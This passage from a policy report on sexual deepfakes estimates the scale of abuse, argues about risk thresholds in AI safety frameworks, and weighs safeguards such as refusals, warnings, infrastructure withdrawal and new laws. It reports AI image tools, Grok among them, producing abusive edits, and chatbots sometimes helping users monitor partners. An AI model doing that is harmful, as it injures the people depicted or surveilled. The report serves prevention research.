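or about 156,000 a year. If a third of these users would otherwise have made the image with another tool, the marginal number is about 104,000. Both shares in the calculation are invented. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the yearly total could be anywhere from about 1,600 to 15.6 million. Even a range that wide is useful, because it tells the company what to measure first. Its own records would show how many abusive requests it blocks, but it would have to review a random sample of delivered images to learn how many it misses. For comparison, Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of Grok's public image conversations involved this abuse, even after X had added restrictions.

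**Harm per abuse.** A fake that its maker looks at once and deletes does less harm than one that reaches a victim's whole school. In research cited by Fontana and colleagues, victims of image-based abuse described isolation, broken relationships and a threat to their sense of existence. An average would hide such cases, so the company should estimate the worst ones separately. If one fake in 1,000 led to such harm, 104,000 fakes a year would mean about 100 such victims.

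**Detection.** The last step is to estimate how likely the company is to notice abuse, and how soon. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool that detects sexual images of children. Software can treat any such image as abuse, but it cannot tell from a sexual image of an adult whether the person consented. An abusive partner who uses only the ordinary menus and uploads a photograph he took himself will look like any other customer.

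Repeating the steps when the product changes matters more than their order. A new "share" button changes the reach, the default requests and probably the number of abuses, even though the model's capabilities stay the same.

### Whether this abuse should have thresholds

There are good reasons to leave abuse of individuals out of thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI sets its threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. Adding common offences could divert attention from the most severe risks. The responses these thresholds require would also do little about undressing apps that already run on other software. At its highest threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards are good enough, and lower thresholds call for measures such as protecting a model from theft.

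Capability is also the wrong thing to measure. Google sets a threshold by working out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Image tools passed that point for sexual deepfakes years ago, so every new one would exceed the threshold and the company would learn nothing from the test. The tools differ in the product built around the model. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has already moved persuasion out of its framework and decided to handle it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

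The opposing case is that a rule that counts deaths or losses in a single incident can never count 100,000 people harmed in separate incidents, however much they suffer in total. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes catastrophic-risk frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Harms that the frameworks omit may therefore get less attention in those laws too. This concern is weakened by other laws that already punish people who share sexual deepfakes and require platforms to remove them, but few of those laws make a developer assess its product before release.

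The strongest reason to set thresholds is that they commit a company to a response in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe the commitments in safety frameworks as "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches a certain level, the company takes a certain step. Product rules rarely have such a trigger. X restricted Grok's image editing only after millions of images and several government investigations. If it had promised beforehand to switch off the feature at a stated rate of abuse, it would have had less room to delay.

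The two cases are compatible if abuse of individuals has its own tier, with milder responses and triggers based on use. Google and Anthropic offer partial precedents. Google's 2026 framework added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks below its main thresholds, with proportionate safeguards, and allows more risks to be added. Anthropic's table of thresholds is headed "capability or usage", and one entry depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system. Neither company has applied these provisions to sexual deepfakes.

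An uptake threshold could have one trigger before release and another after it. Before release, the company would measure the share of plain requests by inexperienced testers that succeed and multiply it by the number of people expected to ask. After release, it would track successful abuses per million users each month. Choosing the trigger levels is difficult. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evidence on harmful AI content comes from databases of reported incidents, not from systematic measurement, so nobody knows what a normal rate is. Existing frameworks mostly avoid numerical limits, even for catastrophic risks. A company could first set a limit on the rise in abuse after a product change, which needs only its own earlier figures.

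A threshold based on the abuse a company detects would also reward it for not looking. A company that reviews 10,000 images and finds 30 cases of abuse would look worse than one that reviews none. The rate should therefore come from a random sample of a fixed size, preferably drawn by outsiders. Fontana and colleagues did this for Grok's public replies without X's help, but most editing tools return images privately, so outsiders could sample them only if the company cooperated or the law required it to.

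## Which safeguards act on the features that matter

A safeguard prevents abuse only if the people it blocks give up, and some of them will find another way. In the worked example from the threat model, mildly inclined people give up after 10 minutes on average and determined people after 1,000. Suppose a company withdraws a tool that takes 10 minutes to find and use, and the next easiest takes 30 minutes. About 14% of the mildly inclined people who would have used the first tool would switch to the second, compared with 98% of the determined ones. The withdrawal would stop about 32,000 mildly inclined people and two determined ones.

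If the next tool took only 11 minutes, about 90% of the mildly inclined people would switch too. Displacement therefore depends on both how much the offender wants the result and how hard the nearest substitute is to reach. A refusal in an app that millions of people already have open may have a much larger effect than closing one undressing site among two hundred.

### Refusals in products people already use

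When a chatbot or photo editor refuses to undress someone, the user has to find another service, decide whether to trust it and perhaps pay. Many curious people will not bother. The best evidence is that Grok's permissive editing produced a surge of abuse that nobody has seen on mainstream tools that refuse. A man set on humiliating his former partner will probably go to an undressing site instead, delayed by only a few minutes.

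Even mainstream products don't refuse every abusive request. *WIRED*, as cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Swimwear is a hard case because a clothing shop has good reason to ask for an image of a model in a bikini, while the same request about a classmate is abuse.

Companies can leave sexual images out of a model's training data, screen the user's request, or check the finished picture before delivering it. Filtering the training data is not enough on its own, since researchers have found that models trained on filtered data can still produce sexual images of children. Checking the finished picture can catch sexual images that came from innocent-sounding requests.

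A likeness check is meant to establish whether a picture shows a real person. Checking faces against a list of celebrities does not protect a classmate. A simpler rule is to refuse to sexualise any uploaded photograph that appears to show a real person. This would also block adults who want such pictures of themselves. A company could let them prove with a live photograph that the face is their own, which would stop a man from using a colleague's profile picture but not an abusive partner who can make the victim pose for the check.

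Blocked attempts are also useful data. According to Medeiros and colleagues, NCMEC received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate sexual images of children. If companies kept similar counts for images of adults, they could see how many people reworded a refused request and how many never tried again.

### Finding a tool

Removing undressing tools from app stores, search results and adverts makes them harder to find. Blocking search terms in the app stores hindered people who typed the obvious word, but many apps that could undress people in images stayed available. Search engines have more left to do. In 2023 Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures, and 99.69% of the searches for deepfakes of a named person returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer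 users away from such sites and undressing tools, and to show warnings.

Removing undressing apps from search results will probably lead many committed users to try other words or another search engine. Removing adverts should lead fewer people to look elsewhere, because someone who has never heard of the apps won't look for a substitute. He may still hear about them from a friend or from someone the services pay to promote them.

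The undressing service that had been mentioned most in Medeiros and colleagues' Reddit data cut those rewards in October 2025, when it changed its terms so that it could end its reward schemes and remove users' credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other services. The free credits had evidently motivated much of the promotion, but the data don't show whether fewer people made images. Few services will withdraw their own rewards, but a platform could treat posts containing referral links as adverts and remove them.

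### Services that many tools depend on

Acting against one undressing site at a time leaves substitutes available. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* draws on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, grouped into five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites through which people use the models |
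| Distribution | Social networks and other places where people share the images |
| Discovery | Communities of deepfake makers, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Platforms that host code and models; hosting, domain-name and sign-in services |
| Payment | Card companies, payment apps, cryptocurrency |

Many undressing websites depend on the same few suppliers. In Indicator's audit of 85 such sites, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 (73%), and Google provided sign-in for 53 (62%). If these suppliers all withdrew at once, they would disrupt most of the sites and leave curious users with fewer easy substitutes. Operators could move to other hosts, so the effect might be brief unless suppliers kept checking for these sites.

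After one supplier withdrew, MrDeepFakes closed permanently, partly because it had lost its data. Posting continued on other sites, but members of such a forum are more committed than someone who tries an undressing app once, so the closure is weak evidence of how many curious users would follow a service to a new address.

Withdrawing third-party sign-in would be a small obstacle, since a service can ask for an email address instead. It could also make customers harder to identify, because a Google login links them to a real account that investigators might trace.

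The 47 attorneys general also wrote to card companies and payment services, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, asking them to stop serving sellers of these tools. Someone who uses only a free image would not notice at first. But sales revenue pays for adverts, commissions and free trials, so losing it could eventually reduce the number of new users. Committed customers could pay in cryptocurrency, for which some sites already offer discounts. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

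The map shows which technologies play a part, but not how much abuse would stop if one of them disappeared. It also has a gap at the model stage, because undressing services seldom disclose which AI model they run. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developers would need to act.

### A ban on models of real people

In spring 2025 the model-hosting site that Hawkins and colleagues had studied banned all content based on the likeness of any real person. It had previously barred only sexual depictions of real people. 404 Media called the new rule a major blow to the trade, but later reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another platform.

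That is about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, if the two sets are comparable. The surviving models could account for a much larger share of use, because thousands of people can use one file and users had most reason to save the popular ones.

Medeiros and colleagues looked for the rule's effects on 4chan. Mentions of models, add-ons and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, and users increasingly exchanged files through other services. The researchers describe this as possible displacement, but they also cite the rule as evidence that hosting companies can act effectively and that the impact can be measured.

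Their data can't establish either conclusion. Collection began on 9 June, after the site had started removing the models, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The June data also cover only 22 days, so at a constant daily rate June would have 29% fewer mentions than July. If the monthly totals are unadjusted, this difference would look like a rise.

The posts suggest that the rule inconvenienced some people. One user wrote that members now had to make celebrity models privately and that he couldn't find those of two women. But guides shared in the same community still led to 156 files depicting 141 female celebrities. The rule probably matters most to people who can't make their own models and so download them, and it hardly affects someone who wants a fake of a classmate.

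### Randomised trials of warnings

Warnings are the only one of these safeguards that researchers have tested by randomly choosing who sees them. Jeremy Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a working fitness website and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The site carried fake adverts for pornography, and visitors did not know they were in a study.

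*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment, in which 419 people clicked on an advert for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 48% of the 99 who read that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

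A further experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, compared threats with offers of help among 474 men. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that messages pointing to confidential therapy deterred about as many people as threats did.

The experiment closest to image-based abuse is the one that Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, ran from August 2019 to March 2020. The fake advert offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked on it. A computer assigned each of them to one of three groups:

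- 102 people went straight to the site's entry page, and 61 (60%) tried to enter;
- 177 first saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 76 (43%) tried to enter;
- 249 saw the same words with a short animation of a man's arrest, and 94 (38%) tried to enter.

With groups this size, the true reduction from the written warning could be anywhere from about 5 to 29 percentage points. The difference between the two warnings could be chance.

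The warnings also seem to have turned back the less motivated visitors more often. Among people who reached the entry page, 64% of the unwarned group clicked "enter", compared with 78% and 80% of those who had already clicked past a warning.

The unwarned group had no extra page to click through, so the extra click may account for part of the effect. A blank notice with a "continue" button would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the click. The fake site also never accepted uploads, so some of the men may only have wanted free pornography and had no picture to upload.

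CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime programmes, rates such warnings "Effective" at reducing access to child sexual exploitation material. It bases this rating on the first and last of these experiments, neither of which offered that material. The trials are good evidence that warnings turn people away from a risky site, but weaker evidence that they reduce the offence itself.

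### Warnings on search engines and a pornography site

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025 it replaced a message about reporting such material with one about the consequences of seeking it, and added links to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new message with 372,000 in five countries that had no warning box. Google employees led the study.

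They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in the countries where the message changed. For example, if repeat searches had fallen from 40% to 34% of sessions where the message changed, and from 40% to 38% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The real estimate was a fall of 3.8 points, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 5.0.

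A comparison limited to European countries gave a larger fall of 5.6 points. Another comparison, of different languages within the same countries, failed because the groups were already diverging before the change. The main estimate measures only the gain from replacing an older warning with a better one. Few people sought help. About 5,000 sessions in the sample, or 0.73%, included a click on one of the links.

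Ó Ciardha and colleagues studied a more committed group on a search engine for the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet that requires special software. The search engine blocked searches for child sexual abuse material and showed a link to a self-help programme instead. After a redesign in September 2025, the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. On days when the site chose messages at random, a neutral message drew clicks 12.17% of the time, so the new layout probably accounts for about half of the rise. Messages about harm to children drew clicks most often.

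The researchers did not detect a fall in searches for the banned material. Given their margin of error, there could have been a substantial fall or a small rise, and they suggest earlier measures on the site had already deterred many users. They counted searches rather than people, so they couldn't tell whether a particular person stopped.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied warnings on Pornhub in the United Kingdom, where a chatbot with prewritten replies began appearing with the warning in March 2022. The site displayed the warning about 4.4 million times and the chatbot about 2.8 million times. The chatbot led to 490 visits to a support service's website and about 68 contacts with its helpline. Searches for child sexual abuse material fell during the project, but the evaluators had no data from before the warning began and no comparison country,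 so they can't show how much of the fall the warning caused.

| Study | Setting | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prichard and colleagues, first experiment | Fake advert for "barely legal" pornography | 419 people in five groups | 73% tried to enter without a warning, 48% after a warning about arrest |
| Prichard and colleagues, image-sharing experiment | Fake site that asked for a sexual picture of a woman | 528 people in three groups | 60% tried to enter without a warning, 43% and 38% with one |
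| Umbach and colleagues | Google Search, new warning against old | About 1.07 million sessions | 3.8 points fewer sessions with a repeat search |
| Ó Ciardha and colleagues | Dark-web search engine | 3.1 million warnings | Clicks for help rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, with no detectable fall in searches |
| Scanlan and colleagues | Pornhub in the United Kingdom | 4.4 million warnings | Searches fell, with no earlier baseline |

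### How far the warning results transfer

None of these studies concerned sexual deepfakes. Most people know child sexual abuse material is illegal, while many young suspects in Seoul said they hadn't realised deepfakes were a serious offence. A warning might therefore work better on deepfakes, because it would tell some users something new. It might also work worse, because someone who sees the picture as a joke may not believe the police would care.

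The participants were also adults. Prichard and colleagues expect their image-sharing results to hold for 15- to 17-year-olds, but they cite a study of legal pornography in which adolescents thought a threat to call the police would be less effective than adults did.

An undressing service has no reason to deter its customers, so the warning would have to come from a search engine, an app store, a social network or a general photo editor. Rao and Thakur (2025) examine messages for people who search for non-consensual intimate images in *Think Twice Before You Search*, and call that use of search under-studied. Pornhub's owner already shows warnings on some such searches, although the British evaluation covered only warnings on searches related to child abuse.

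Companies should refuse outright where they can. The written warning in the image-sharing experiment reduced attempts to enter by 28%, so about 720 of every 1,000 people who would otherwise have continued still would. A warning is more useful where refusal would be too blunt, such as when a search might come from a worried parent or when someone is about to post an edited picture of another person.

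None of the experiments followed participants after they left, so we don't know how many went elsewhere. The higher entry rate among people who had clicked past a warning suggests that curious users would be less likely to go elsewhere than committed ones. A search engine could test this by showing a warning on a random half of searches for undressing tools and counting how many people in each half then visited such a tool.

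### Removal on notice

By the time a platform removes an image that a victim has reported, the offence has already happened. Removal can shorten the time the image is public, and it may make sharing less rewarding for someone who wants an audience. It does nothing to stop a man from keeping the fake on his phone, and little to stop him from sharing it in a private chat.

American platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours. The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, sets the same limit and requires companies to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Companies can recognise copies by the picture's digital fingerprint, but an offender with a tool that makes a fake in one minute can produce a new one with a different fingerprint.

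Forty-eight hours is also a long time in a school, where most of a year group may see an image in one evening. The victim has to know that the image exists and get through the complaints process. Fontana and colleagues cite 2026 research that found platforms' reporting processes often opaque, hostile and ineffective. Committed sharers can move to sites that ignore removal requests, but casual ones probably won't go to that trouble for a joke, so removal may end many of their cases even if it prevents few from starting.

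### Laws against the tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares one. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examines 63 laws in 44 American states and finds that only five explicitly deal with technology companies or tools. The laws in California and New York cover the removal of images by platforms and websites, while those in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas cover the tools used to make them.

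A law's wording determines which tools it covers. Tennessee's law covers technology designed to create the material, so it fits an undressing app but probably not a general face-swapping app. Arkansas's law can cover a general image generator, but only after someone has used it to make a sexual deepfake. The attorney general can then sue the provider if it lacked reasonable safeguards.

Minnesota passed a broader ban in May 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to undress someone in an image. The law doesn't cover the underlying AI models, so it doesn't apply to a developer who releases one for others to download.

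The British Act goes further in some respects. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a new offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool that can generate purported intimate images. Read literally, this could include an ordinary image editor, so the offence's scope will depend largely on how courts and prosecutors limit it. A separate offence covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

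The government also intends to make creating or requesting a fake intimate image a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, the law that regulates online platforms in Britain, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). Platforms have to take active steps against priority offences instead of waiting for complaints.

It is too early to judge the British ban. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide from the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect. However, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note from the law firm DWF the following week, explains that only certain provisions started that day. Researchers measuring the ban's effect will have to count from the date the offence itself begins.

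The European Union has also taken steps to ban undressing tools under its AI Act. Medeiros and colleagues write that it has deferred the ban until at least December 2027. That date is doubtful, because the European Commission proposed the same month for the delayed start of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are separate from the ban.

A ban on tools may deter curious people more than a ban on making images would, since it doesn't rely on the police finding each user. If operators block a country or leave its app stores, casual users lose the easy option, though committed users can still look for a service that ignores the law. Enforcement so far has covered a small part of the market: San Francisco's city attorney shut down 10 undressing websites, while Ding and Suresh counted nearly 200 undressing programs. A ban may have a greater effect indirectly, because a clear offence gives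 app stores, hosts and payment companies a reason to stop dealing with the remaining services.

### Sextortion and partner abuse

Safeguards on image tools can prevent only a minority of sextortion. In Thorn's survey, 13% of the young people who had experienced it said the offender had made a deepfake nude. If every image tool had refused to make one, some of those offenders would have tricked the victim into sending a real picture instead. Refusals would be more effective against classmates than against practised fraudsters.

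Measures that make sextortion less profitable apply whether the image is real or fake. Payment companies could delay a first transfer to an unknown recipient, watch for many small payments from teenagers to the same account and close accounts that victims report. Offenders would move to gift cards or cryptocurrency, but with each change they would lose some victims who can't easily pay that way. Social networks could hide young users' friend and follower lists by default. An offender could still make threats but would find it harder to name the people who would see the picture.

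Support for victims acts on the fear that sextortion depends on. Victims who learn that strangers seldom carry out these threats may be less likely to pay. That reassurance applies less to offenders the victim knows, who carried out their threats about four times as often as strangers in Thorn's survey. Services such as Report Remove also let children have their images blocked without telling the offender. The research on sextortion includes no randomised trial of these measures, so the case for them is based on how the crime works.

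Account security probably protects victims of partner abuse more than any image filter does. A victim may need new passwords, a separate phone contract and a check of which devices still have access to her accounts. Phone makers and account providers could make shared access easier to see and end. But Freed and colleagues warned that cutting off an abuser's access can provoke violence, so a victim may need a domestic abuse service to help her decide when to do it. Alerting the abuser when she changes a setting could also put her in danger.

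AI companies can still help. A chatbot should refuse to help a user monitor or threaten his wife as firmly as it would if the target were a stranger. The models that Lyu and colleagues tested did not always do this. Image tools should refuse to undress a partner in a photo even if the user says she agreed. Both rules matter most when AI would give the abuser something he can't already get through his access to his partner.

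### The safeguards compared

The last column rates the evidence that each measure reduces offending, not whether it is worth having for other reasons.

| Safeguard | Feature affected | Offender affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in mainstream chatbots and editors | Ease and speed | Curious and impulsive people; committed ones mostly go elsewhere | Moderate: comparison of Grok with tools that refuse, but no controlled test |
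| Removal from app stores, search results and adverts | Ease of finding a tool | People who didn't know the tools existed, especially through adverts | Weak: researchers tracked listings, not users |
| Withdrawal of hosting, sign-in and payment | Ease and price | Casual users, if many suppliers act together | Weak: one large closure, followed by posting elsewhere |
| Ban on models of real people | Ease and realism | Hobbyists who rely on other people's models, mostly of celebrities | Weak: no data from before the rule |
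| Warnings | Perceived risk, and time for second thoughts | Undecided people | Strong for turning people away from risky sites; untested for sexual deepfakes |
| Removal on notice | Built-in distribution | People who want a public audience | Weak for offending, though it can limit harm |
| Bans on undressing tools | Ease and price | Casual users, if operators withdraw | None yet: the laws are too new |
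| Payment checks and hidden contact lists | None of the five; they reduce the income and leverage from sextortion | Strangers who want money | Indirect: offenders depend on both, but there are no trials |
| Account security and victim support | None of the five; they reduce access and fear | Partners and former partners; sextortion offenders | Indirect: good evidence that offenders exploit access, little on results |
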